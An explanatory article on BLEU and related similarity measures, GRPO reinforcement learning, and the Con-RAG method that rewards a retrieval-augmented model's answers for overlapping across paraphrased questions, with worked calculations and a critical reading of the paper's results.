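# BLEU and other word-overlap rewards for making language models answer consistently

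## BLEU, group-based reinforcement learning and output consistency

Language models often give different answers to questions that mean the same thing. For example, a bank's chatbot might give different instructions to a customer who asks "How do I close my savings account?" and one who asks "What steps should I take to shut down my savings account?" *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, uses this pair of questions and introduces Con-RAG, a method that trains a model by reinforcement learning to answer more consistently. Con-RAG rewards each answer for sharing words with the answers to other wordings of the same question, as measured by BLEU, a score that translation researchers have used since 2002. BLEU takes very little compute, which matters because training needs hundreds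 of comparisons per step. However, two texts can share most of their words and still disagree, or share hardly any and agree. Several groups have tried rewards that track meaning more closely, but these usually take more compute.

Some variation between answers does no harm in a recipe or a travel tip, but it can cause problems for a bank. If the bank's assistant tells one customer that the balance must be zero before the account can be closed, and tells another only that any branch can close it, the second may arrive with money still in the account and have good reason to complain. The bank's compliance staff approved one procedure and cannot easily tell which version customers have received. A hospital has the same problem if its assistant tells one patient to fast for eight hours before a blood test and tells another, who phrased the question differently, to skip breakfast.

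### Consistency and accuracy

Lexical consistency is how much wording the answers to equivalent questions share, while information consistency is how much content they share. "Visit any branch with photo ID" and "Take your passport or driving licence to one of our offices" have no words in common, but a customer following either would do much the same thing. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning but changes almost none of its wording.

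The Con-RAG paper measures both kinds of consistency by taking the answers to five wordings of a question, comparing each pair and averaging the results. For lexical consistency, the comparison is a BLEU score. For information consistency, a larger language model judges whether each pair is consistent, yes or no. For long answers, it is instructed to answer yes if both present the same core information. The information consistency score is closer to what a bank cares about, though any mistakes the judging model makes will affect it.

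Consistency is separate from accuracy, which is whether an answer is right. A model that answers "Sydney" to every phrasing of a question about Australia's capital is consistent but wrong. A model can also be accurate but inconsistent, for example if it gives one customer instructions for closing an account by phone and another instructions for closing it in the app, and both methods work. This second case applies to open-ended questions, because when a question has a single short answer, a model that gets every wording right is also consistent.

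A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same when questions are reworded, even if its answers often differ in content and wording. The Con-RAG researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, on ELI5, a set of questions that call for explanations several sentences long. The model worked inside a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which looks up documents for each question and puts them in the model's prompt. Before any consistency training, a judging model rated 74.0% of its answers to the original questions correct, and 71.3% of its answers to reworded ones. Yet only 62.8% of the pairs of answers conveyed the same information, and lexical consistency, measured by BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, was 8.6. The researchers had switched off random sampling for the test, so chance in the choice of words does not explain the disagreement. Part of it came from the lookup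 step, because a reworded question often brought up different documents.

### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues devised BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, to score translation systems without paying people to read the output. It compares a candidate text with a reference text by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. A single word is a unigram and a pair of neighbouring words is a bigram.

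Take this pair:

- Candidate: "the branch can close the account" (6 words)
- Reference: "your local branch can close the savings account" (8 words)

BLEU first computes the candidate's precision, the share of its n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the count, so each n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Without clipping, a candidate that just repeated "the" six times would have perfect unigram precision here. The actual candidate contains "the" twice and the reference contains it once, so only one of the two counts. The other four words all match, so the clipped unigram precision, p₁, is 5/6. Of the candidate's five bigrams, "branch can", "can close" and "close the" occur in the reference, so the bigram precision, p₂, is 3/5.

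The second step takes the geometric mean of the precisions, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. For BLEU-2, this is the square root of 5/6 × 3/5, or 0.707. BLEU-1 uses only the unigram precision. "BLEU" without a number usually means BLEU-4, which uses sequences of up to four words. Unigram precision measures little more than word choice, and adding longer n-grams makes the score stricter about word order and exact phrasing.

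Precision on its own favours very short texts. The one-word candidate "branch" would have a unigram precision of 1. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU-n = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

With c = 6 and r = 8, the penalty is exp(−1/3), or 0.717. For the one-word candidate it would be exp(−7), less than 0.001. The final scores are 0.717 × 0.833 = 0.597 for BLEU-1 and 0.717 × 0.707 = 0.507 for BLEU-2.

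BLEU is not symmetric. Treating the longer sentence as the candidate and the shorter one as the reference changes every ingredient:

| | Short sentence as candidate | Long sentence as candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped unigram precision | 5/6 | 5/8 |
| Clipped bigram precision | 3/5 | 3/7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.717 | 1 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.597 | 0.625 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.507 | 0.518 |

BLEU's asymmetry is harmless in translation, where one text is the system's output and the other is a professional translation. With two answers from the same model, neither is the natural reference, so Con-RAG's consistency measure averages the scores from both directions of every pair.

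BLEU also accepts several references at once. It caps each n-gram's matches at the highest count in any single reference, and it calculates the brevity penalty from the reference closest in length to the candidate. Suppose we add "go to the branch and close the account" to the example as a second reference. It contains "the" twice, along with both bigrams that failed to match before. Every unigram and bigram in the candidate now has a match in a reference, so both precisions rise to 1 and only the brevity penalty lowers the score, to 0.717. Adding references makes BLEU more tolerant of different phrasings, but only if someone has anticipated those phrasings and included them.

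BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) describes how BLEU adds up the matches over all the sentences in the set and divides by the total number of n-grams in the system's output. Across thousands of sentences, some four-word sequence is bound to match, but a single short answer may have no such match. Because BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for each n-gram length, one precision of zero makes the whole score zero. For example, "visit your local branch" compared with "visit the local branch" matches three of four words and one of three bigrams, but neither of its two trigrams, so its BLEU-3 is 0.

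Smoothing repairs this by altering the counts slightly. NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing, offers several methods. One replaces a zero count with a small number ε. Another, which Chin-Yew Lin and Franz Josef Och proposed in 2004, adds 1 to the numerator and the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the trigram precision in the example becomes 0.1/2 and BLEU-3 is 0.23. Adding 1 to the bigram and trigram counts instead gives precisions of 2/4 and 1/3, and a BLEU-3 of 0.50 for the same two four-word sentences. BLEU scores for short texts are therefore hard to compare between studies unless the studies use the same smoothing. The choice also affects training runs that use BLEU-3 or BLEU-4 as the reward.

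### Other measures of similarity

ROUGE-L, used mostly for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the account example, that sequence is "branch can close the account", whose five words make up 5/6 of one sentence and 5/8 of the other. The score is often the harmonic mean of the two fractions, here 0.71. Like BLEU, ROUGE-L is a lexical metric, so it counts a synonym as a miss.

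BERTScore measures how similar tokens are instead of requiring exact matches. A neural encoder turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector that reflects the sentence around it. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Averaging these best-match similarities over the reference's tokens gives recall, and averaging them over the candidate's tokens gives precision. BERTScore is usually the harmonic mean of the two. Because the raw scores fall in a narrow range, Zhang and colleagues rescale them against the average score of randomly paired sentences.

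A sentence embedding compresses a whole text into one vector, and the cosine between two such vectors measures how similar the texts are. This measure is symmetric, and a program can encode each answer once and then compare it with many others using little computation. A drawback is that a small word such as "not" may shift the vector only slightly.

An entailment classifier takes two texts in order and estimates whether the first, if true, makes the second true, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "visit a branch with your passport" entails "visit a branch", but not the reverse. Running the classifier in both directions therefore tests whether two answers are equivalent, and they count as the same if each entails the other. This test is stricter than comparing embeddings when one answer adds or omits a condition, but it requires two model runs per pair.

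### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Any of these measures can act as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Con-RAG uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics problems. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward, then compares each answer's actual reward with that prediction. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

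A round of training begins with a group of G answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt. The model picks its words with some randomness, so the rollouts differ. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than other methods because its training signal comes entirely from comparing each answer with the other answers in its group.

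The reward function then gives each rollout a score rᵢ, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four rollouts earn BLEU rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.4. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 0.141. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last rollout more likely and the first less likely, and the two average ones have no effect on it.

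Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards keeps their relative positions but discards their scale. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 therefore produce the same four advantages as rewards of 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70. A difference of one hundredth in BLEU, which may come from an article or a comma, can affect the model's update as much as a difference of two tenths.

Next comes the update itself. For each token, the algorithm computes a ratio ρ: the token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the version that produced the rollout. It then maximises the smaller of two quantities, averaged over tokens and rollouts:

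ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

The clip() function keeps the ratio between the two limits. Con-RAG sets ε to 0.2; this ε is unrelated to the one in BLEU smoothing. For a rollout with an advantage of +1.41, raising a token's probability increases the clipped quantity until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, after which the quantity stays at 1.70. For a rollout with a negative advantage, lowering a token's probability brings no further gain once the token is 0.8 times as likely as before. The limits keep one lucky or unlucky batch from changing the model too much.

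GRPO can also subtract a KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty compares the trained model with a frozen copy from an earlier stage, usually the starting point, and a weight β sets its strength. DeepSeekMath estimates it token by token as

q − log q − 1,

where q is the frozen copy's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. If the two agree, q is 1 and the penalty is 0. If training has halved a token's probability, q is 2 and the penalty is 0.31. Earlier PPO practice subtracted such a term from the reward. GRPO puts it directly into the training objective, so it does not disturb the calculation of advantages.

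The weight given to the penalty, β, varies between papers. DeepSeekMath sets it to 0.04, while *AgentMath* (2025), also on mathematical reasoning, omits the penalty to let the model explore more freely. Con-RAG omits it when the reward depends partly on a correct answer, and sets β to 0.05 when the reward measures only agreement. This makes sense because checking answers against the truth already limits how far a model can drift while its reward rises, and a reward for agreement alone lacks that check.

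If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, whether 0, 0.7 or 1, the model learns nothing from the group. The mean equals each rollout's reward, so the numerator of every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so AgentMath adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes every advantage 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term then still affects the model, and its training procedure sets such groups aside until it has collected enough samples with non-zero advantages to fill a batch. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that a group contributes less when the reward function scores most of its rollouts alike, even if most of them are wrong. With BLEU, exact ties are common among one-word answers but unusual among long ones, which nearly always differ by a word or two.

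### Matching a reference answer and matching the other answers

GRPO needs a numerical reward for each rollout, which can come from any source. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) computes BLEU between each rollout and one or more reference answers written beforehand by people or stronger models. Con-RAG's group similarity reward instead averages a rollout's BLEU scores against the model's own answers to the other wordings of the question, so it needs no reference answer.

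Reference rewards and agreement rewards can push training in opposite directions. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and produces four rollouts, three answering "Sydney" and one "Canberra". Similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. A reference reward compares each rollout with "Canberra", so the "Canberra" rollout gets 1 and the others get 0. An agreement reward gives each rollout the share of the other three that it matches, so each "Sydney" rollout gets 2/3 and the "Canberra" rollout gets 0.

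| Rollout | Reward for matching the reference | Advantage | Reward for matching the other rollouts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" (three of these) | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | +0.58 |
| "Canberra" | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

The two rewards give advantages that are equal in size but opposite in sign, so training on the reference makes "Canberra" more likely, while training on agreement makes it less likely. If three of the rollouts had been "Canberra" and one "Sydney", the two rewards would have produced identical advantages. Training on agreement strengthens whichever answer most of the rollouts share, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often the majority is right before training.

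The Con-RAG paper is optimistic on that point, arguing that a made-up answer is unlikely to stay the same across different wordings and retrieved documents, whereas a correct one has a stable basis. This is plausible for slips and inventions, but less so for a misconception common in the training data, which a model may repeat however the question is worded.

A reference reward requires someone to supply the references, and for an open-ended question a single reference gives only one of many acceptable answers. Suppose a customer can close an account by phone or in the app. If the reference mentions only the phone, a rollout that recommends the app loses reward even though its advice is good. A reference reward also improves consistency only indirectly, by pulling the answers to every wording of a question towards the same reference. An agreement reward improves consistency directly and needs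 only questions and their paraphrases, which is its main attraction for long answers.

This training method has no way to correct a mistake that all the rollouts share. If all four give the wrong answer "Sydney", each matches the other three, so every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0. The KL penalty still acts on the model, but it pulls the model towards its starting point, where "Sydney" was already the most likely answer.

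## Con-RAG: rewarding answers for overlapping across paraphrased questions

Con-RAG has some protection against mistakes that all the rollouts share, because different wordings of a question may retrieve different documents. If one misleading document causes an error, answers based on other documents may not repeat it.

Faisal Hamman and six colleagues posted the first version of *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* in October 2025 and presented it at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The current version, dated 23 November 2026, uses the name Paraphrased Set Group Relative Policy Optimization (PS-GRPO) for the training algorithm and adds a sixth dataset and two more competing methods. It also replaces the abstract's claim that Con-RAG improves both consistency and accuracy with the weaker claim that it improves consistency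 and preserves accuracy.

### Where the disagreement comes from

A retrieval-augmented system has a retriever that finds documents and a generator that writes the answer. The retriever in the Con-RAG experiments searches a copy of Wikipedia divided into 512-token passages. An encoder called e5-base-v2 turns each passage and each question into a vector, and the system puts the five passages closest to the question into the generator's prompt. Rewording the question moves its vector, so the five closest passages may change.

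The researchers measure consistency at three points. Retriever consistency is the average Jaccard overlap between the sets of documents retrieved for two wordings of a question. Jaccard overlap is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of five that share two documents have an overlap of 2/8, or 25%. For generator consistency, the researchers give the model the same documents for every wording and compare its answers. For end-to-end consistency, the retriever finds documents separately for each wording, as it would in use.

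These scores, in percent, are for Llama-3.1-8B before any consistency training. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions whose answers are a few words long.

| Dataset | Retriever overlap | Generator, lexical | Generator, information | End-to-end, lexical | End-to-end, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 67.3 | 88.5 | 53.0 | 77.8 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 15.1 | 74.2 | 8.6 | 62.8 |

The overlap figures mean that two wordings typically share a little over two of their five documents. On TriviaQA, 22% of answer pairs disagree when each wording retrieves its own documents, and 12% disagree when the documents are the same. On ELI5, the figures are 37% and 26%. So even a retriever that returned the same documents for every wording would leave about half the disagreement on TriviaQA and about two thirds of it on ELI5.

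Con-RAG trains only the generator. Training can make the model give the same answer from different documents, but it does not make the retriever's choices more consistent. The researchers suggest training both parts together as a next step.

### The PS-GRPO reward

Ordinary GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one prompt. PS-GRPO takes n paraphrases of a question and samples g rollouts for each. If oᵢⱼ is the j-th rollout for paraphrase i, its group similarity reward is

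rᵢⱼ = 1/((n − 1) × g) × Σ BLEU(oᵢⱼ, oᵤᵥ),

where the sum runs over every rollout v of every paraphrase u other than i. Rollouts for the same wording never enter each other's rewards.

The algorithm then computes advantages separately for each paraphrase, using the mean and standard deviation of that paraphrase's g rewards. A small example shows a side effect of this. Suppose the model generates two rollouts for each of four paraphrases of the savings account question. In some rollouts it tells the customer to phone, and in others to visit a branch. Similarity is 1 between rollouts that give the same instruction and 0 otherwise.

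| Wording | Rollouts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phone, phone | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | phone, phone | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | phone, branch | 0.67, 0.33 | +1, −1 |
| 4 | branch, branch | 0.17, 0.17 | 0, 0 |

Wording 4's answers differ most from the others, but its two rollouts tie, so the model learns nothing from them. All the learning in this batch comes from wording 3, and wording 4 improves only if that change carries over to it, which is plausible because the same weights produce all the answers. With BLEU, the two branch answers would rarely tie exactly. One would share a few more incidental words with the phone answers, perhaps an opening such as "to close your account", and dividing by the standard deviation would turn that small difference in reward into a full-sized advantage.

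If the training data include correct answers, the total reward is α times the group similarity reward plus γ times an accuracy reward. The accuracy reward is token F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the rollout's words that occur in the reference answer and the share of the reference's words that occur in the rollout. For the reference "Canberra", the rollout "It is Canberra" has shares of 1/3 and 1, so its F1 is 0.5. Con-RAG sets both weights to 1 for short answers. For long answers it sets γ to 0, so the reward depends only on agreement, and the small KL penalty restrains the model.

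Hamman and colleagues chose BLEU as the similarity measure partly because BLEUBERI had already found it effective as a reward.

### The number of comparisons

With n paraphrases of a question and g rollouts for each, there are n × g rollouts, and each must be compared with the (n − 1) × g rollouts for the other paraphrases. Five paraphrases with six rollouts each need 30 × 24 = 720 BLEU calculations per question. The researchers trained with six paraphrases and four rollouts each, which would need 24 × 20 = 480. The total grows with the square of both the number of paraphrases and the number of rollouts per paraphrase.

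To save time, Con-RAG compares each rollout with only one randomly chosen rollout from each of three other paraphrases, which cuts the number of comparisons from 480 to 24 × 3 = 72. This sampling gives the right reward on average but adds noise. The noise seems to do little harm. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the researchers tried samples ranging from a single rollout to five rollouts from each of five paraphrases. End-to-end information consistency was 60.5% with the smallest sample and 59.8% with the largest. Generator consistency was higher with the largest sample, at 76.2% compared with 70.8%, but average GPU power also rose from 441 to 492 watts.

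Scoring each pair once and using the result for both rollouts would halve the comparisons again, from 480 to 240, but this is exact only for a symmetric measure, such as the cosine between two embeddings. BLEU is not symmetric because it measures precision but not recall, and swapping the two texts turns precision into recall, by the definitions in Ethayarajh and Sadigh's *BLEU Neighbors* (2020).

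The two directions can give very different scores when the answers differ greatly in length. For example, suppose a three-word answer is compared with a nine-word answer that contains all three words. With the short answer as the candidate, precision is 1 but the brevity penalty is exp(−2), so BLEU-1 is 0.135. With the long answer as the candidate, precision is 3/9 and there is no penalty, so BLEU-1 is 0.333. Using one score for both would give at least one answer the wrong reward.

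### Results on short answers

The experiments use two open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Training updates all their weights. The reward is BLEU-1 for short answers and BLEU-2 for long ones. During training, rollouts stop at 16 tokens on the short-answer datasets and 64 on the long-answer ones. Sixty-four tokens is around 50 words, so the reward for a long answer depends only on its opening sentences.

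Two of the accuracy measures are exact match, which requires the output to be the correct answer and nothing else, and relaxed match, which requires only that the correct answer appear somewhere in the output. If the correct answer is "Canberra", the output "It is Canberra" passes only relaxed match. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, in percent. Supervised fine-tuning here means training the model to reproduce the correct answer to each paraphrase word for word.

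| Method | Exact match | Relaxed match | End-to-end, lexical | End-to-end, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 56.0 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 77.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.0 | 29.0 | 51.3 | 58.2 |
| Con-RAG | 77.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 | 91.3 |

Con-RAG raises exact match by 21 points but relaxed match by only 9. Any output that passes exact match also passes relaxed match, so the other 12 points come from a change of format. The share of outputs that contained the correct answer along with other words fell from 18% before training to 6% afterwards. Both parts of the reward encourage shorter outputs, because extra words lower BLEU-1 and token F1. This is convenient for users but doesn't add knowledge. Relaxed match favors longer outputs, which have more chances to contain the right words, so 9 points may slightly understate the real improvement.

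A run on Qwen-2.5-3B without the accuracy reward gives a cleaner test of what agreement does alone:

| Reward (Qwen-2.5-3B, TriviaQA) | Exact match | Relaxed match | End-to-end, information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (plain RAG) | 42.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 |
| Agreement only | 51.5 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Token F1 only | 54.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| Agreement plus token F1 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 81.8 |

Exact match rose from 42.0 to 51.5, which the Con-RAG paper cites as evidence that training on agreement improves accuracy, but relaxed match rose by only one point, so nearly all of that gain is in format. The last row is better evidence that agreement helps accuracy, because the two rewards together add ten points of relaxed match, while each alone adds one to three. The paper doesn't establish why they combine so well, and these figures have no error bars.

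The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on TriviaQA deserves little weight. The researchers attribute the method's poor results to its penalising every phrasing except the reference, such as "Nov. 16, 2025" where the reference has "November 16th, 2025". But a model trained to reproduce the reference strings should do well on exact match, and this model's exact-match score fell by more than half. Its relaxed-match score fell from 74% to 29%, which looks more like a training run that went wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, supervised fine-tuning raised exact match from 37.0% to 39.7%, compared with 45.0% for Con-RAG.

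### How the researchers made the paraphrases

Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, wrote the paraphrases in advance. For short-answer datasets, its prompt included the correct answer and required every paraphrase to have exactly that answer. Without this safeguard, the meaning of the questions shifted. For example, the model reworded "What nationality was Person X?" as "What was the ethnic background of Person X?", for which "American" is no longer a good answer.

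The researchers measured the drift on HotpotQA by testing untrained Llama-3.1-8B on both kinds of paraphrase. Exact match was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on paraphrases written with access to the answer, and only 27.4% on paraphrases written without it. They report no case of the answer leaking into a paraphrase, and the tested model was never given the answer.

This allows a fair test of whether a model responds to wording alone. It also makes the test easier than real use, because a bank's customers do not check that their wording has the same answer as somebody else's. It also qualifies the claim that the method needs no correct answers, since the agreement-only run on TriviaQA had no accuracy reward but its paraphrases still relied on the answers.

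Paraphrases that change a question's meaning would do more damage in the training data than in the test data. If a paraphraser turned "How do I close my savings account?" into "How do I stop paying into my savings account?", the reward would push the model towards giving the same instructions for both. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, the paraphrasing prompt didn't include the answer, and the researchers say that the problem doesn't arise there. Their accuracy figures offer some support. Llama's accuracy fell by less than three points on both datasets when the questions were reworded, compared with almost ten on HotpotQA when the paraphraser lacked the answer.

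### Results on long answers

Exact match doesn't work for explanations several sentences long, so Llama-3.3-70B judges whether each answer is factually correct. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the two long-answer datasets. It includes a version of GRPO that rewards each rollout for BLEU overlap with a reference answer instead of with the other rollouts.

| Dataset | Method | Judged accuracy | End-to-end, lexical | End-to-end, information |
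|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | Plain RAG | 74.0 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| ELI5 | Supervised fine-tuning | 51.0 | 15.3 | 40.8 |
| ELI5 | Con-RAG | 78.0 | 14.6 | 72.7 |
| Natural Questions | Plain RAG | 61.0 | 14.2 | 53.2 |
| Natural Questions | Supervised fine-tuning | 22.0 | 37.1 | 36.2 |
| Natural Questions | GRPO on reference BLEU | 52.0 | 19.2 | 47.5 |
| Natural Questions | Con-RAG | 59.0 | 22.8 | 59.3 |

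Con-RAG improves information consistency by about ten points on ELI5 and six on Natural Questions, without using any reference answers. Accuracy rises four points on one dataset and falls two on the other. Almost all of Llama's accuracy scores are whole percentages, which would fit a test set of about 100 questions. If so, those changes amount to only four and two questions, and "preserved" fairly describes accuracy on both datasets.

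Supervised fine-tuning shows that similar wording does not guarantee agreement in content. On Natural Questions, its answers had the most similar wording of any method, as measured by BLEU, but they agreed the least in content and had very poor accuracy.

GRPO on reference answers did worse than Con-RAG on consistency and judged accuracy, and worse than the untrained system on information consistency and judged accuracy. Its answers did become more like the references, with ROUGE rising from 26.9 to 37.4, while Con-RAG's ROUGE fell to 23.5. Hamman and colleagues conclude that agreement across paraphrases is a better training signal than a single reference. The result supports that for this dataset and this reward, but other references might give a different outcome.

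The two methods new to the current version also learn from reference answers. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use a capable model such as GPT-4 to generate training data. The model paraphrases a question, answers each paraphrase and cuts each answer to one or two words. Given these short answers and the original correct answer as multiple-choice options, it then picks the best one for each paraphrase. The researchers train a smaller model on the resulting pairs. Chain of Guidance (CoG) suits factual questions, but one or two words are too short for the explanations that ELI5 requires.

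The other method, consistency alignment training (CAT), comes from *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024). It first fine-tunes a model on paraphrased instructions, each paired with the original response. The model then answers every paraphrase and grades its own answers against the correct one, giving 0 for the wrong type of answer, 1 for the right type but wrong content, and 2 for a correct answer. Despite the method's name, this reward does not compare the answers with each other. A final round of training makes the answers graded 2 more probable than the rest.

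On ELI5 with Qwen-2.5-3B, CoG and CAT had lower information consistency (20.4% and 25.5%) than plain RAG (35.3%) and Con-RAG (42.8%). Judged accuracy was 40.2% for CoG, 43.6% for CAT, 38.0% for plain RAG and 58.0% for Con-RAG.

That 20-point gain over plain RAG is the largest accuracy improvement in the paper's long-answer results, but it is measured against a weak baseline, in which untrained Qwen always takes the most probable word. In a separate test, the researchers let the same untrained model choose its words with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.5). Judged accuracy rose from 38.0% to 52.0%, and information consistency rose to 37.7%. Con-RAG beats that stronger baseline by six points in accuracy and five in consistency.

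#### Different documents and different datasets

For Natural Questions, the researchers also sorted the questions by how much the documents retrieved for different wordings of the same question overlapped. The figures are Llama's information consistency, in percent.

| Document overlap | Share of questions | Plain RAG, end-to-end | Con-RAG, end-to-end | Plain RAG, same documents | Con-RAG, same documents |
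|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 31 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 67.0 | 74.8 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 68.4 | 75.6 |
| Above 0.5 | 24 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 76.1 |

Con-RAG helps most where the documents differ most, with a gain of almost 14 points in the first row and under 3 in the last. Training therefore made the answers depend less on which documents the system retrieved, as well as on the question's wording. For a bank, that is welcome if the documents all describe the same procedure, but less so if one of them is out of date and the answer should depend on which one the system found.

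A model could also earn a high agreement reward by learning a few safe, generic answers. To test for this, the researchers trained Llama on one long-answer dataset and tested it on the other. They reasoned that stock answers from one dataset would be wrong on the other, so accuracy would fall sharply while consistency stayed high. After training on Natural Questions, the model's accuracy on ELI5 was 74.0%, the same as plain RAG, and its information consistency was 69.5%, up from 62.8%. After training on ELI5, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 57.0%, compared with 61.0% for plain RAG, and its consistency was 56.8%, up from 53.2%.

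So roughly 60 to 70% of the consistency gain carried over, which makes memorised stock answers an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence against a general habit of saying less or opening every answer the same way, because such a habit would transfer just as well. The two datasets are also similar, since both contain general-knowledge questions that the system answers from the same copy of Wikipedia.

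### What the model judge can miss

Llama-3.3-70B judges information consistency in the Llama experiments and GPT-4o judges it in the Qwen ones, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Some of the gap between Llama's 62.8% and Qwen's 35.3% on ELI5 may come from GPT-4o being a stricter judge.

The judge never receives the question. For short answers, it gets two outputs and has to decide whether they are consistent, which is sometimes impossible without the question. "1969" and "20 July 1969" agree if the question asked for a year, but the first is incomplete if it asked for a date. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their judge the question along with both answers.

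For long answers, the Con-RAG prompt does specify that both respond to the same question, but the judge has to decide what counts as core information. If only one of two answers mentions that the balance must be zero, a judge could reasonably call them consistent, and the customer with money in the account would still be stuck. The judge would also count two vague answers as consistent if both told the customer to contact the bank. The paper's checklist marks research with human subjects as not applicable, so it seems nobody compared the judge's verdicts with people's.

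The improvement is still worth taking seriously, because Con-RAG's reward is BLEU and the judge plays no part in training, so the model could not learn the judge's weaknesses. A judge is also a better choice here than word overlap, since Raj and colleagues report that measures based on meaning, such as entailment, match people's views of consistency more closely than BLEU and ROUGE do.

### Why accuracy might rise, and what happens when it doesn't

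Hamman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains in accuracy. One is that training on paraphrases works like data augmentation in image recognition, where a model trained on cropped and flipped copies of a picture learns to ignore the cropping and flipping. Training on several wordings of a question would likewise teach the model to respond to what they have in common. The TriviaQA runs on Qwen suggest that this effect is small by itself. When the agreement term was switched off, leaving only the token F1 reward, the same training procedure raised relaxed match by just 2.4 points.

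Their other explanation is that made-up answers are harder to reproduce than correct ones. This fits the larger gain from combining the two rewards, since the accuracy reward makes the answer most rollouts share more likely to be correct.

The researchers accept that Con-RAG can produce answers that are consistent but wrong. They argue that this is still better than inconsistent wrong answers, which leave users with contradictions as well as errors. This argument has some merit, since a bank that gives every customer the same wrong instruction will hear about it and can fix it with one correction. The researchers also report that accuracy improved or held steady as consistency rose in their experiments.

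Consistent errors are common in the paper's own results, though. On MuSiQue, a set of difficult questions that each require several facts, Con-RAG reached 72.3% information consistency but only 25.0% relaxed match. Even if all answers agreed on the questions the model got right, those questions would account for at most 25 of the 72 points, so at least 47 must come from questions it got wrong. The same calculation for plain RAG, with 48.2% consistency and 12.0% relaxed match, gives at least 36. Con-RAG made the model right about twice as often on MuSiQue, but it probably also made its wrong answers more consistent.

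Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked models each question 15 times with some randomness, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all the samples meant the same thing as the model's most probable answer. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The study did not vary the wording of a question or any documents, so models might not repeat some of these errors across Con-RAG's paraphrases. It still shows that a model can give the same false answer in every sample, and that larger models do not solve the problem.

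These errors are also harder to catch. A common way to find errors is to sample several answers and flag the question if their meanings vary. Tan and colleagues measured how often this method rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing would score 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, it scored 92% on inconsistent errors and 52% on self-consistent ones. If consistency training turns some inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones, a bank that relies on disagreement as a warning sign will lose that warning for those questions. A second model can restore part of it, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

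## A worked example: how BLEU can rank a wrong answer above a reworded correct one

BLEU compares words instead of meanings, so Con-RAG's reward can give a low score to a correct answer that is reworded and a high score to a wrong one that copies the usual wording (the surface-form problem).

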